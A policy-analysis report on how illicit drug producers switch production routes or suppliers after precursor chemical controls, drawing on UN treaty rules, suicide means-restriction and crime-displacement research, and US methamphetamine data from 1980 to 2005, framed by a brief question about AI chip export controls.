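# How illicit producers switch routes after precursor bans, and whether AI capability can be reached by as many routes

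## Precursor controls, production routes and how a switch is measured

A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of a finished product. Ephedrine, an ingredient of some cold medicines, is a precursor of methamphetamine. Governments restrict such chemicals because illegal drug producers and bomb makers depend on them, and producers often respond by switching to a production route that doesn't need the restricted chemical. The speed and cost of switching vary widely. Some controls appear to have cut supply for years, while others made no visible difference. Since 2022 governments have also restricted exports of the chips that developers use to train artificial intelligence, which raises the question of whether developers who lose access to those chips can reach the same capability another way.

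An essential chemical is used in production but doesn't become part of the product, like the potassium permanganate used to make cocaine. Officials use the word "precursor" more loosely. In the glossary of its *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, defines a precursor as a starting material in general, and adds that people sometimes reserve the word for chemicals on the treaty lists. In explosives policy, the word covers any ingredient of a homemade explosive.

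A production route is one way of making an end product, and it is identified by its starting input. A cocaine producer who replaces potassium permanganate with sodium permanganate still starts from coca, so the route is the same. A methamphetamine producer who gives up ephedrine has to start from something else, so the route changes.

### The treaty, national lists and watch lists

The international rules rest on the UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances (United Nations, 1988). The convention, adopted in Vienna, came into force in November 1990, and 191 states and the European Union now belong to it. Under article 12 (UNODC, 1988), governments must monitor international trade in the chemicals listed in Table I and Table II. They must also seize shipments when there is enough evidence that the chemicals are going to illegal manufacture, and ensure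 that traders keep shipping documents for at least two years. The article does not ban any chemical outright. National laws range from record-keeping requirements to near-total prohibition, so the term "precursor ban" often refers to a rule that only requires paperwork.

Both tables carry these duties. For Table I chemicals, the exporting country must also, if asked, notify the importing country before a shipment leaves. The notice gives the names and addresses of the seller and buyer, the substance, the quantity, and the expected date and point of entry, so the importing country can check whether the buyer is genuine and object in time. By November 2024, 122 governments had formally asked for such notices, some of them for Table II chemicals too. INCB has run an online system for the notices since 2006, and Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment* reports that it covered over 34,000 planned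 shipments in 2025. In March 2025, the system helped authorities stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor that had been under international control only since December 2024, according to INCB's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). So notification can catch a chemical within months of its listing, though a stopped shipment does not show whether the buyer found the same chemical elsewhere.

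Adding a chemical to the tables takes longer than stopping a shipment. A government or INCB proposes the chemical, INCB assesses it, and the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs must approve it by a two-thirds majority. The decision binds governments 180 days after the UN Secretary-General sends it to them. For the 18 chemicals that the Commission approved on 19 March 2024, controls took effect about eight and a half months after the vote. The drafters of the treaty expected producers to look for replacements, and the treaty requires INCB to consider "the possibility and ease of using alternate substances" for both legal industry and illegal manufacture. The tables held 51 chemicals at the end of 2024. Justice Tettey, a UNODC laboratory chief, told the Commission in December 2025 that it had added 28 precursors in just over a decade (CND Blog, 2025).

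Article 12 exempts pharmaceutical preparations, so the treaty does not cover a cold tablet containing pseudoephedrine even though pseudoephedrine itself is listed. INCB has long asked governments to control such preparations through their own laws.

National lists often go further than the tables. INCB knows of some 50 countries that control at least one chemical the treaty does not cover. National rules can also depend on the destination. In September 2026 China raised the number of chemicals that need an export permit for the United States, Mexico and Canada from 16 to 18. It kept a separate list of 41 for Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan (Xinhua, *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada*, 2026). Exports of the same chemicals to other countries need no such permit, so a buyer could order through a third country.

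Regulators also keep watch lists, which are weaker than the binding lists. INCB maintains a surveillance list of unscheduled chemicals (those outside the two tables) that illegal producers are known to use. It includes designer precursors, which are close relatives of listed chemicals made to fall outside the law. Only governments can see the list, according to INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*. A voluntary version of the notification system has covered unscheduled chemicals since 2022, and authorities in 80 countries and territories were using it by July 2025, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). The United States has a stronger surveillance list, because a supplier who sells laboratory goods with reckless disregard for their illegal use risks a civil penalty, under the law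 summarised in the Federal Register's *Special Surveillance List of Chemicals, Products, Materials and Equipment* (2025). On the day China extended its permit list, its narcotics control office also warned companies to keep two further chemicals out of illegal channels, according to Xinhua's *China warns against diversion of two chemicals for narcotics production* (2026).

Many of the chemicals police now find are not controlled under the treaty. In the year to November 2024, governments shared reports of more than 500 incidents through an INCB platform. The incidents involved 147 chemicals, of which 18 were under international control. Because these figures count types of chemical rather than tonnage, they cannot show what share of drug production uses unlisted chemicals.

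### Route substitution, supply shift and product substitution

Some producers give up when a chemical becomes hard to get. Those who continue have several options, which are easily lumped together as "adaptation".

Route substitution means making the same product from a different starting input. After Mexico restricted ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, methamphetamine producers switched to a route based on another controlled precursor, phenyl-2-propanone (P2P).

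In a supply shift, producers keep the same input but change the seller, the form or the country. In Egypt, traffickers have tried to get pseudoephedrine by buying medicines from community pharmacies.

Product substitution changes the end product. Some users in Australia took the industrial chemical 1,4-butanediol instead of the drug GHB, and in March 2024 the government made 1,4-butanediol a border-controlled drug.

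These responses call for different remedies. After a supply shift, a government can police the remaining sellers or extend its rule to medicines, and the original listing may still be sound. After route substitution, it has to find the new input and decide whether it can restrict that input without too much harm to legal industry. After product substitution, the old list may be irrelevant, because the new product may not require anything on it.

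A market can also switch routes when no individual producer does. US controls on ephedrine reduced small-scale domestic production of methamphetamine, and imports from Mexico took a larger share. The new suppliers were largely different people from the producers who had lost their ephedrine. To users and hospitals, this may look the same as a producer changing route.

### What each kind of evidence can show

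Forensic profiling provides the most direct evidence of a change of route. Chemists look for traces in a seized sample that indicate the starting input. Methamphetamine, for example, exists in two mirror-image forms, of which the d-form is much more potent. Production from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine gives mainly the d-form, whereas production from P2P gives an even mixture of both, so a rise in mixed samples suggests a move to P2P. A sample that is mostly d-form is weaker evidence of ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, because producers can refine a mixture until the d-form predominates. Chemists then have to rely on by-products to identify the route. Even a clear P2P result may not show which pre-precursor (a chemical from which a precursor can itself be made) the producer started with. Profiles also cover only seized drugs, which may differ from those that got through.

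Seizures of chemicals show what traffickers are trying to obtain, often before the finished drug appears, but INCB warns that reported seizures generally reflect the level of enforcement at the time. Listing a chemical gives customs officers a reason to look for it and legal grounds to seize it, so seizures can rise after a control even if trade in the chemical is falling. Reporting is also incomplete. By November 2024, 115 of the 191 treaty members had submitted their 2023 data, and only 33 governments described methods of diversion or manufacture. A new chemical may therefore appear to spread across countries partly because more of them are reporting it.

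Price and purity come closer to what a control is meant to change. If a chemical becomes scarce, output should fall, and the drug should become more expensive or weaker. But a crackdown on smugglers can have the same effect, and a fall in demand can hide a shortage by holding the price down. Purity may also stay high during a shortage if buyers insist on a strong product. US controls in the 1990s did not change methamphetamine purity in Hawaii, where users preferred the high-purity form called "ice", though prices there might have shown an effect. The indicators also don't always change together. After a 1992 US rule on chemicals used in cocaine production, cocaine seizures fell by 29%, but price and purity did not change.

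Hospital and treatment admissions measure harm, which is what most people care about, but they are the least direct evidence of how a drug is made. Admissions can fall because fewer people use the drug or because each dose does less damage. When Mexico cut pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 11% in Texas and 12% in Mexico, but surveys found no drop in the number of US users. The likeliest explanation proposed so far is that the methamphetamine had become less potent. If so, admissions fell partly because producers had switched routes, but someone looking only at admissions would have concluded that producers had failed to switch. Treatment admissions also depend on how many places clinics have.

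### Interrupted time-series analysis

Most estimates of the effects of precursor controls come from one research team, led by James Cunningham, and use one method. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviewed the team's twelve studies, which cover about two dozen regulations in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

The method is interrupted time-series analysis. The analyst takes a regular series, such as monthly purity, learns its pattern, and asks whether the level jumps when the rule takes effect. In its simplest form the model is

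Y(t) = ω · S(t) + N(t)

Here Y(t) is the figure for month t, and S(t) is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards. N(t) is everything else that moves the series, including its trend, its seasonal pattern and the tendency of each month to resemble the last. The aim is to estimate ω, the size of the jump. More elaborate versions let the effect build up or fade. The method is better than comparing the averages before and after the rule, because that comparison would show a fall for a drug that was already getting weaker, even if the rule had no effect. It assumes that N(t) behaves the same way before and after the rule.

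Its main weakness is that it cannot separate the rule's effect from those of other events at about the same time. The US restricted sodium permanganate in December 2006, and Cunningham's team found that cocaine purity then fell by 35% and the price doubled. But that July Colombia had appointed a new defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, who shifted the country's anti-drug effort from spraying coca fields to targeting laboratories and shipments. Between 2006 and 2009 cocaine seizures rose by 60% and laboratory closures by 26%. Cunningham's team compared cocaine with heroin and marijuana, which is a good check against events that disturb every drug market at once, but not against events that affect only cocaine, such as the Colombian campaign.

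Giommoni raises three related problems. First, rules often come in clusters. Canada introduced three between January 2003 and January 2004. In the model, the first two raised US methamphetamine purity by about 16 and 14 percentage points, and the third lowered it by 14. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would produce all three effects. Second, carbon dating suggests that 18 to 24 months pass between the coca harvest and a sale on an American street, yet the estimated effects on cocaine begin at once. The team explains this by saying that producers held no stocks of the chemicals, which is easier to believe of methamphetamine because its supply chain is shorter. Third, the analyst has to choose a start date. Two of the studies date Mexico's tightening from November 2005, when imports began to fall, and another dates it from January 2005, when officials had only decided to act.

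Giommoni finds the results for US methamphetamine controls in the 1990s convincing, partly because other researchers using different data agree with them. He seems right to have more doubts about the results for Canada, Mexico, cocaine and heroin, though he does not conclude that the findings are wrong.

### Switching lag and switching cost

Switching lag is the time from the start of a control until either supply recovers or a new route becomes dominant. Supply has recovered when price, purity or volume is back near its earlier level. A new route is dominant when it accounts for most of the product.

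Supply recovery and the new route's dominance can be years apart, and either can come first. After the US controls of the 1990s, methamphetamine supply recovered sooner in the Southwest, probably because Mexican precursors were nearby, and that recovery needed no new route. A new route can also become dominant without supply recovering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that producers make 90 units of a drug from ephedrine and 20 from P2P, and a control cuts the ephedrine figure to 10. The P2P share rises from 18% to 67% although P2P production has not increased, and total supply falls by almost three quarters. Someone looking only at forensic shares would infer a rapid switch.

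The measured lag also depends on the starting date. A lag counted from the Commission's vote in March 2024 would be more than eight months longer than one counted from the date the listing took effect, and producers could use those months to build up stocks or try another input.

Switching cost is the burden that changing routes puts on producers, whether in price, purity, lost output or added risk. Researchers almost never see producers' accounts, so they infer this burden from the market, which involves all the difficulties described above. Some of the burden is temporary, such as the output lost while producers learn a new method, but some lasts, as when the new route gives a weaker drug or needs an input that is riskier to buy. A control that imposes a lasting burden can keep reducing harm after every producer has switched.

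## Do people switch when a means is removed? Evidence from suicide and crime prevention since the 1960s

Many people believe that someone who is determined enough will always find another way. If they are right, restricting an input changes how an outcome comes about but not how often. Researchers have tested this belief most thoroughly on suicide, where the data are far better than for illegal drugs. Official statistics count deaths by method every year, so nobody has to infer the total from what police happened to seize. Criminologists later asked the same question about theft, burglary and fraud. (Anyone affected by this subject can reach a crisis line at any hour, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.)

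The most useful figure is the offset, which is the rise in deaths by other methods divided by the fall in deaths by the restricted one. An offset of 0% means nobody switched, and 100% means the restriction saved no lives. At 40%, total deaths still fall by 60% of the drop in deaths by the restricted method, so a rise in other methods does not prove that a restriction failed, though people often read it that way.

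### Coal gas in Britain

In the 1950s, British homes used coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide and accounted for half of all suicides in England and Wales. To save money, suppliers began to make gas from oil and later switched to North Sea natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide (Clarke, 2012). The episode is a good natural experiment because nobody chose the timing with suicide in mind. The table gives Clarke's figures for selected years, with the figures for other methods found by subtraction.

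| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1960 | 5,112 | 2,499 | 2,613 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1966 | 4,994 | 1,593 | 3,401 |
| 1969 | 4,326 | 790 | 3,536 |
| 1972 | 3,770 | 197 | 3,573 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that gas suicides fell by 2,345 between 1963 and 1975, while suicides by other methods rose by 324, offsetting 14% of that fall. Total suicides fell by 35%, while they were still increasing in most other European countries.

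The offset depends heavily on the years chosen. From 1958 to 1977 it is 48%, and the total fell by only 26%. (Clarke attaches the 35% figure to this longer period, but his table doesn't support that.) However, much of the extra rise came between 1958 and 1963, when suicides by other methods rose by 685 while gas deaths fell by only 269. Most of that early rise probably had a cause other than switching.

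National totals can also hide switching by particular groups. Kreitman's *The coal gas story* (1976) broke down the figures for 1960 to 1971 by age and sex. Gas suicides fell markedly in every group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. Suicides by other methods generally rose, sharply in some groups, which Kreitman saw as a sign of compensation. So some people probably did switch, even in the case most often cited against the "another way" belief.

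Unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, and suicide in Britain had previously risen with unemployment. This suggests that a drop in the number of suicidal people does not explain the fall in total suicides. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* found that suicides by methods other than gas still closely followed unemployment, with a correlation of +0.88 between 1955 and 1980. Rising unemployment, rather than switching from gas, may therefore explain part of the rise in suicides by other methods.

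The arrival of a new method also tests whether people switch. If they only choose among methods, deaths by the new method should be offset by fewer deaths from the old ones, leaving the total unchanged. According to *Suicide epidemics*, a study of how new methods spread, the male suicide rate in England and Wales rose from 22.1 to 28.6 per 100,000 between 1919 and 1935, as gas suicides became common. The rate for gas rose by 7.4, while the rate for all other methods fell by only 0.9. The Depression may have contributed to the rise, but it would be odd for it to raise the rate for one method alone.

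### Countries where other methods rose

Other countries besides Britain also changed their gas supply. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, compared suicide rates before and after the change in 13 places. Gas suicides fell in all of them. Suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and showed no clear change in three.

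Even in the Netherlands, switching could explain less than half of the rise in suicides by other methods, assuming everyone who would have used gas had switched. Between 1962 and 1973 the gas suicide rate fell from 14.0 to 0.4 per million, while the rate for other methods rose by about 34 per million, two and a half times as much. The overall rate rose by 31%, so something else was also pushing Dutch suicides up. West Germany and Belgium show the same pattern.

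Scotland's figures are harder to dismiss as evidence of switching. Its gas suicide rate fell by 4.0 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975, while the rate for other methods rose by about 3.1, offsetting roughly 76% of the fall. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) argued that suicidal tendencies happened to be increasing in both Scotland and the Netherlands, which masked the benefit of the safer gas, but they conceded that their evidence could not rule out switching. Later regressions did not settle whether people had switched. In *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, Lester reviews his own team's work and reports signs of switching in the Netherlands but no apparent sign of it in Scotland, even though switching alone could account for the whole Scottish rise.

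Lim and colleagues pooled 29 restrictions on pesticides, gases and medicines to try to avoid the problem of national trends. Suicides by the restricted poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000, while suicides by other methods fell by 0.09. If everyone had switched methods, suicides by other methods should have risen by about as much as those by the restricted poison fell, so this is fairly good evidence against full replacement.

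Their second test probably can't rule out full replacement. They fitted a line using the change in other methods to predict the change in the restricted poison, and found a slope of −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). They took a slope of −1 to mean full replacement, but other methods varied much more from case to case than the restricted poison did. A rough calculation from the two spreads suggests that full replacement would have produced a slope of only about −0.16, which lies inside their interval.

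### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka and South Korea

Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates in the mid-1990s, 47 per 100,000, and pesticides caused about 80% of the deaths. The government banned the most toxic products in stages between 1984 and 1997. Sri Lanka had 3,772 fewer suicides in 2005 than in 1995, a fall of 44%.

A second round of bans removed three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to estimate the trend from 2001 to 2010, extended it to 2015, and compared it with the actual deaths. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend predicted and 394 more by other methods, an offset of 42%. Overall there were 495 fewer suicides, with a 95% confidence interval from 191 to 828. (The three figures come from separate models, so they don't add up exactly.)

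Switching looks much smaller in the raw rates. Between 2011 and 2015 the pesticide suicide rate halved, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while the rate for other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1. The rate for other methods had been falling before the bans, so the trend-based calculation counts a nearly flat rate as an increase. Both calculations are legitimate, but the trend-based one comes closer to showing what would have happened without the bans, provided the old trend would have continued.

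If people switched slowly, the offset should have grown from year to year. In Knipe and colleagues' figures, it rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2013, then fell back to about 40% in 2014 and 2015. Five years is a short period, but hospital records cover a longer one. According to *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* (2025), pesticide admissions fell considerably between 2004 and 2019, and deaths from other kinds of poisoning did not rise to offset the drop in pesticide deaths.

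Sri Lankan farmers seem to have managed without the banned products, since rice yields rose over the period. Total pesticide use partly recovered in 2013 while pesticide suicides continued to fall, so a general disappearance of pesticides from farms can't explain the fall in suicides.

Some of the switching was to similar products. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* reports that, after the bans, the pesticides left on sale came to account for most of the remaining pesticide deaths in one farming region. The national total still fell, but the regulator also had to consider which products people might switch to next.

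South Korea banned a pesticide in stages in 2011 and 2012. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (2026) tracks the results over 12 years using interrupted time-series analysis, the method Cunningham's team used for precursor controls. Pesticide suicides fell faster than before over the first three years rather than dropping at once, as one would expect if households were using up old stock. Suicides by another method increased, but this does not appear to be switching, because the increase had begun more than three years before the ban and the people who died by the two methods had substantially different demographic profiles.

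Taiwan's experience was less encouraging. After Taiwan's pesticide bans of the 1980s and 1990s, pesticide suicides fell by 67% between 1987 and 2010, but the overall suicide rate first fell and then rose above its starting level. Lim and colleagues point to economic change and rising unemployment in the 1990s to explain the rise. They may well be right, but after two decades it is very difficult to tell whether people gradually switched methods or suicide rose for separate reasons.

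### Barriers at bridges

A barrier on one bridge leaves every other bridge unchanged, so the nearest alternative is almost identical. If people switched readily in any setting, we would expect them to switch bridges after a barrier went up.

An earlier meta-analysis, summarised in *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (2025), found some switching. Suicides fell by 86% at sites with new barriers or similar changes but rose by 44% at nearby sites. Across the cities, suicides by the same method fell by a net 28%. The net fall could be this large despite the 44% rise because the percentages apply to different starting numbers.

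*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) updated that work with 17 studies, most of them of bridges. Where authorities restricted access without adding other measures, suicides at the site itself fell by 91%. At nearby sites of the same type, the rate after the change was 0.99 times the rate before (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.38). The ratio was also 0.99 at more distant sites of the same type. At sites of a different or unspecified type it was 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58), so some people may have switched to those places.

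For all suicides by any method, the ratio was 0.97 (interval 0.83 to 1.14). Strictly, barriers have never been shown to save lives overall. But well-known sites account for only about 1% of suicides in Australia, so even a perfect barrier would barely change the national total. Suicides by the same method, which are a better test, fell by 23%.

Governments have mostly accepted the case for barriers. In September 2026 two US senators, one from each party, introduced a bill to help states and cities build them. The bill followed a sharp drop in suicides at the Golden Gate Bridge since workers installed a net there (Maxwell 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill*). Economists are less settled on how much switching to assume. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* (2025) describes three studies that estimated the benefit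 of restricting a means: one assumed full substitution, one a little and one none.

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent review, supports restriction but also found evidence of switching for domestic gas and car exhaust. It collected 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies. The best evidence of a fall in overall suicide was for pesticide bans, with reductions of 7% to 45% in the better studies. It rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, often because the reviewers had not published a plan in advance or listed the studies they left out, though some of those reviews date from before publishing a plan was usual.

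### What makes one option a substitute for another

In 1987 the criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke proposed that someone who can no longer commit one crime is likely to turn to another only if the two have similar "choice structuring properties". These are the features of a crime that affect whether someone chooses it, such as the skill and equipment it takes, the risk of arrest, the likely payoff and how the offender feels about doing it. In *Displacement* (1994), a review of the early studies, Hesseling adds that offenders are more likely to switch when they already know the alternative.

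The same reasoning applies to suicide. Few people switched from gas, and Clarke thinks this is because they found the other methods unacceptable. An observer might count half a dozen alternatives, but the person concerned might not see any of them as an option.

When England required steering locks on new cars only, thieves turned to older cars, which offered the same reward for the same skills. Germany required the same device on all cars, old and new, so thieves had no unprotected cars to switch to. Car theft there fell at once and stayed down.

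Germany later reduced motorcycle theft by accident. From 1980 it enforced a helmet law, which made thieves who rode off without a helmet easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Over the same years, car thefts rose by about 6,100, only 6% of the drop in motorcycle thefts, and bicycle thefts declined. Bicycles are easier to steal than motorcycles but worth much less, and stealing a car takes different skills, so neither was a good replacement.

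One weakness of the idea is that anyone can list relevant properties after seeing whether people switched. The idea is more useful when an analyst compares the properties first, predicts whether people will switch, and then checks the prediction.

### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists call switching "displacement", which includes moving to another place, time, target, technique or type of crime. They also look for the opposite effect, "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls outside the area or targets that a measure protects, perhaps because offenders don't know where the protection ends.

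Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as locks, gates and better lighting. The evaluations included 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the measure's direct target, appeared in 27%. According to Clarke, 68 of the 102 studies showed no displacement, 39 showed some diffusion, and displacement never cancelled the whole gain. In Liverpool, the authorities put 3,178 lockable gates across alleys behind terraced houses. Burglary also fell in nearby streets without gates, and in the first year the scheme saved £1.86 in burglary costs for every pound spent.

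Later reviewers asked the same question about police work concentrated on small areas, as in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), and about larger areas. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, much like Guerette and Bowers, concludes from the research that displacement is the exception and that benefits spread at least as often as crime is displaced.

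These figures probably understate switching somewhat. An evaluator who watches only the next few streets will miss a burglar who drives across town or takes up fraud. Hesseling notes that several kinds of displacement can happen at once, and that some researchers doubt whether anyone can measure the total. Switching is also difficult to study over larger areas, and *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, the review of such areas, found only 43 suitable studies. Still, the unobserved switching would have to be very large to cancel the gains, and the reviews contain no sign that it is.

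### From a person in crisis to a business

Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing one means prevents suicide, which seems to come from strong inner motives, then removing opportunities should prevent most crime too, since most crime "seems less deeply motivated". This argument is reasonably convincing for impulsive theft but much less so for drug production, because the strength of a motive matters less there than how long it lasts and whether someone is paid to act on it.

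Suicidal crises often pass and many attempts are impulsive, so a delay gives the person time to recover or accept help. Some people may make another attempt later if nobody treats the underlying problem, but many will not. An illicit producer who loses a chemical, by contrast, still has customers, staff and debts the following month, and so has a strong reason to keep looking for a replacement.

Prices also encourage switching. When a restriction makes a drug scarce, its price tends to rise, which increases the reward for anyone who finds another way to make it. Nothing comparable happens when a gas company removes carbon monoxide from its supply. Producers can also learn from each other, whereas each person in crisis faces the decision separately. One chemist who finds a workable route can sell it or teach it to others, so a market can switch even if most of its original producers never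 would have.

Clarke maintains that the approach can work against any crime, "however determined the offenders". For organised crime, though, he relies mainly on studies that map the steps of a crime. These studies can show where to intervene, but not whether the offenders would then find another way.

Even so, profit-seeking producers don't always switch. In the United States, criminals who copied the identity of other people's mobile phones cost the industry up to $800 million a year at the peak in 1996. Phone companies changed their systems and eliminated this kind of fraud, and Clarke reports no shift to the next most common kind, obtaining service with false identity papers. Both frauds produced free calls, but the second probably took more work and carried a greater risk of being caught for each phone.

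For chemicals, then, it matters how closely the alternatives match the restricted input in skill, cost, risk and payoff. A government that lists one chemical but not a similar one is in much the same position as England was when it put steering locks only on new cars.

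## Methamphetamine in the United States, 1980 to 2005

Between 1980 and 2001, the US government tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors six times. Producers responded to the first rule by changing route. After that, they mostly kept the new route and looked for forms of the same chemicals that the rules didn't cover. Purity and hospital admissions still fell sharply after some of the rules. The best-documented fall, in 1995, may have resulted more from the closure of a few suppliers than from any new rule.

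### From P2P to ephedrine, and from powder to tablets

The first rule took effect on 11 February 1980, according to *Scheduling Actions* (2024), a list that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) maintains. The rule put P2P in the same legal category as methamphetamine. Producers turned to ephedrine, which federal law did not yet restrict. The switch took eight years at most, since by 1988 ephedrine was important enough for Congress to regulate it. A closer estimate is difficult because the earliest data that Cunningham's team used start in 1983. The switch probably gave users a stronger drug, because ephedrine produces more of the potent d-form than P2P does.

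The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 required companies that dealt in listed chemicals to keep records, report to the authorities and give notice of imports and exports. It covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, but only as bulk powder. Congress exempted over-the-counter medicines containing them after the companies that sold those medicines lobbied hard. The act also covered phenylacetic acid, which is used to make P2P, and this made it harder for producers to go back to the old route.

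DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*, an account from the mid-1990s, reports that investigators found ephedrine tablets at an illegal laboratory within a month of the act's passage. The listing took effect on 18 March 1989, according to DEA's *List I and II Regulated Chemicals*, so at least one producer seems to have had a replacement ready before the rule applied. Mail-order companies met much of the demand for tablets. One distributor in Pittsburgh diverted more than 9,000 pounds of them to a group in southern California.

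The later rules closed one exemption at a time. The table uses the start dates in Cunningham's studies, which sometimes differ from the legal dates.

| Start date | What the rule newly restricted | What stayed exempt |
|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | P2P | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine |
| November 1989 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder | Tablets and capsules |
| August 1995 | Products with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Ephedrine combined with other drugs; pseudoephedrine products |
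| October 1996 | Ephedrine combined with other drugs | Pseudoephedrine products |
| October 1997 | Pseudoephedrine products | Blister packs |
| October 2001 | Larger shop purchases of pseudoephedrine | Blister packs |

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) report in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that each of the federal acts from 1988 to 2000 pushed producers towards sources still unregulated. Most of these moves were supply shifts, since a tablet contains the same ephedrine as the powder. The move from ephedrine to pseudoephedrine was strictly a route substitution, because the starting chemical changed. But the two chemicals are closely related and give the same form of the drug, so it is more sensible to treat this move as a supply shift too.

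Trafficking groups based in Mexico, which had no chemical control laws at the time, instead bought powder in bulk from abroad. In 1994, US customs officers at Dallas/Fort Worth airport seized two shipments totaling 5.7 metric tons that were bound for fictitious Mexican firms. Dutch authorities stopped another 6.4 tons. Investigators linked the seizures to more than 70 tons of chemicals that came from the Czech Republic through three Swiss brokers. US rules did not directly apply to this trade unless a shipment crossed US territory.

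### Hospital admissions, arrests and purity

Cunningham and Liu published a study of hospital admissions in 2003 and one of arrests in 2005. They and Callaghan then studied purity in *Impact of US and Canadian precursor regulation on methamphetamine purity* (2009). The next table gives their estimates of the change after each rule, as compiled in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray's systematic review of 26 studies.

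| Start date | Hospital admissions | Arrests in California | Purity, continental US |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | −35% (California) | −44% | −17 points |
| August 1995 | −48% to −71% (California, Arizona and Nevada) | −51% | −68 points |
| October 1996 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| October 1997 | −25% to −77% (same three states) | −60% | −29 points |

After the 1989 rule, purity took about three years to start recovering and passed 80% of its old level within five. One laboratory had tablets within a month, so how quickly one producer finds a replacement is a poor guide to how quickly a whole market will. The market may have taken longer because there were not enough tablets. Foreign powder may have done more than tablets to restore the supply, since the five-year period ended in 1994, when customs officers discovered how much powder was heading for Mexico.

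The market recovered faster after 1995. Hospital admissions in the three states began to rise again after six months. They took about a year to start rising again after the 1997 rule, although voluntary treatment admissions in California stayed lower for four years.

### The supplier closures of 1995

In the mid-1990s, a few American companies supplied a large part of the illegal trade. The DEA reports seizing more than 25 metric tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from three of them between May and December 1995. One manufacturer had bought about 191 tons in the 17 months to May 1995, and investigators confirmed that most of it became tablets for methamphetamine traffickers.

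*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used Californian data to measure what happened next. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions for methamphetamine fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, and the share of arrestees who tested positive for it fell by 55%. There was little sign that users switched to other drugs. Admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, though hospital admissions for alcohol rose slightly.

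The price was back near its old level after four months, but purity, hospital admissions and arrests took 18 months to get close to theirs. An analyst with only price data would therefore have estimated the switching lag at four months, even though hospitals were still seeing many fewer methamphetamine patients at that point than before.

Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, even though drug use among arrestees had more than halved. According to a summary in Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, The Oregonian reported that crime and addiction both fell in 1995–96 and again in 1998–99, when the authorities had interrupted the flow of chemicals. US crime was falling throughout those years anyway, so this is weak evidence that the shortages reduced crime.

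It is also unclear how much of the 1995 shock came from the closures and how much from the rule on ephedrine tablets. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute it to the government's effort against suppliers, while Cunningham's team attributes a nearly identical fall in purity to the rule. Giommoni and colleagues count the two separately among the 14 effective interventions in their review, but both probably describe the same event.

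Supply seems to have dried up after DEA moved against the companies, rather than when the exemption for ephedrine tablets legally ended, which makes the closures the more likely cause. DEA's list dates the end of the exemption to April 1994, 16 months before the start date that Cunningham's team used. Figures from Santa Cruz County (1998) show that methamphetamine cases in emergency departments were still increasing in the first half of 1995 and only fell in the second half. Local epidemiologists also reported shortages in San Diego, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Ending the exemption may still have helped, because the same law required distributors to register with DEA.

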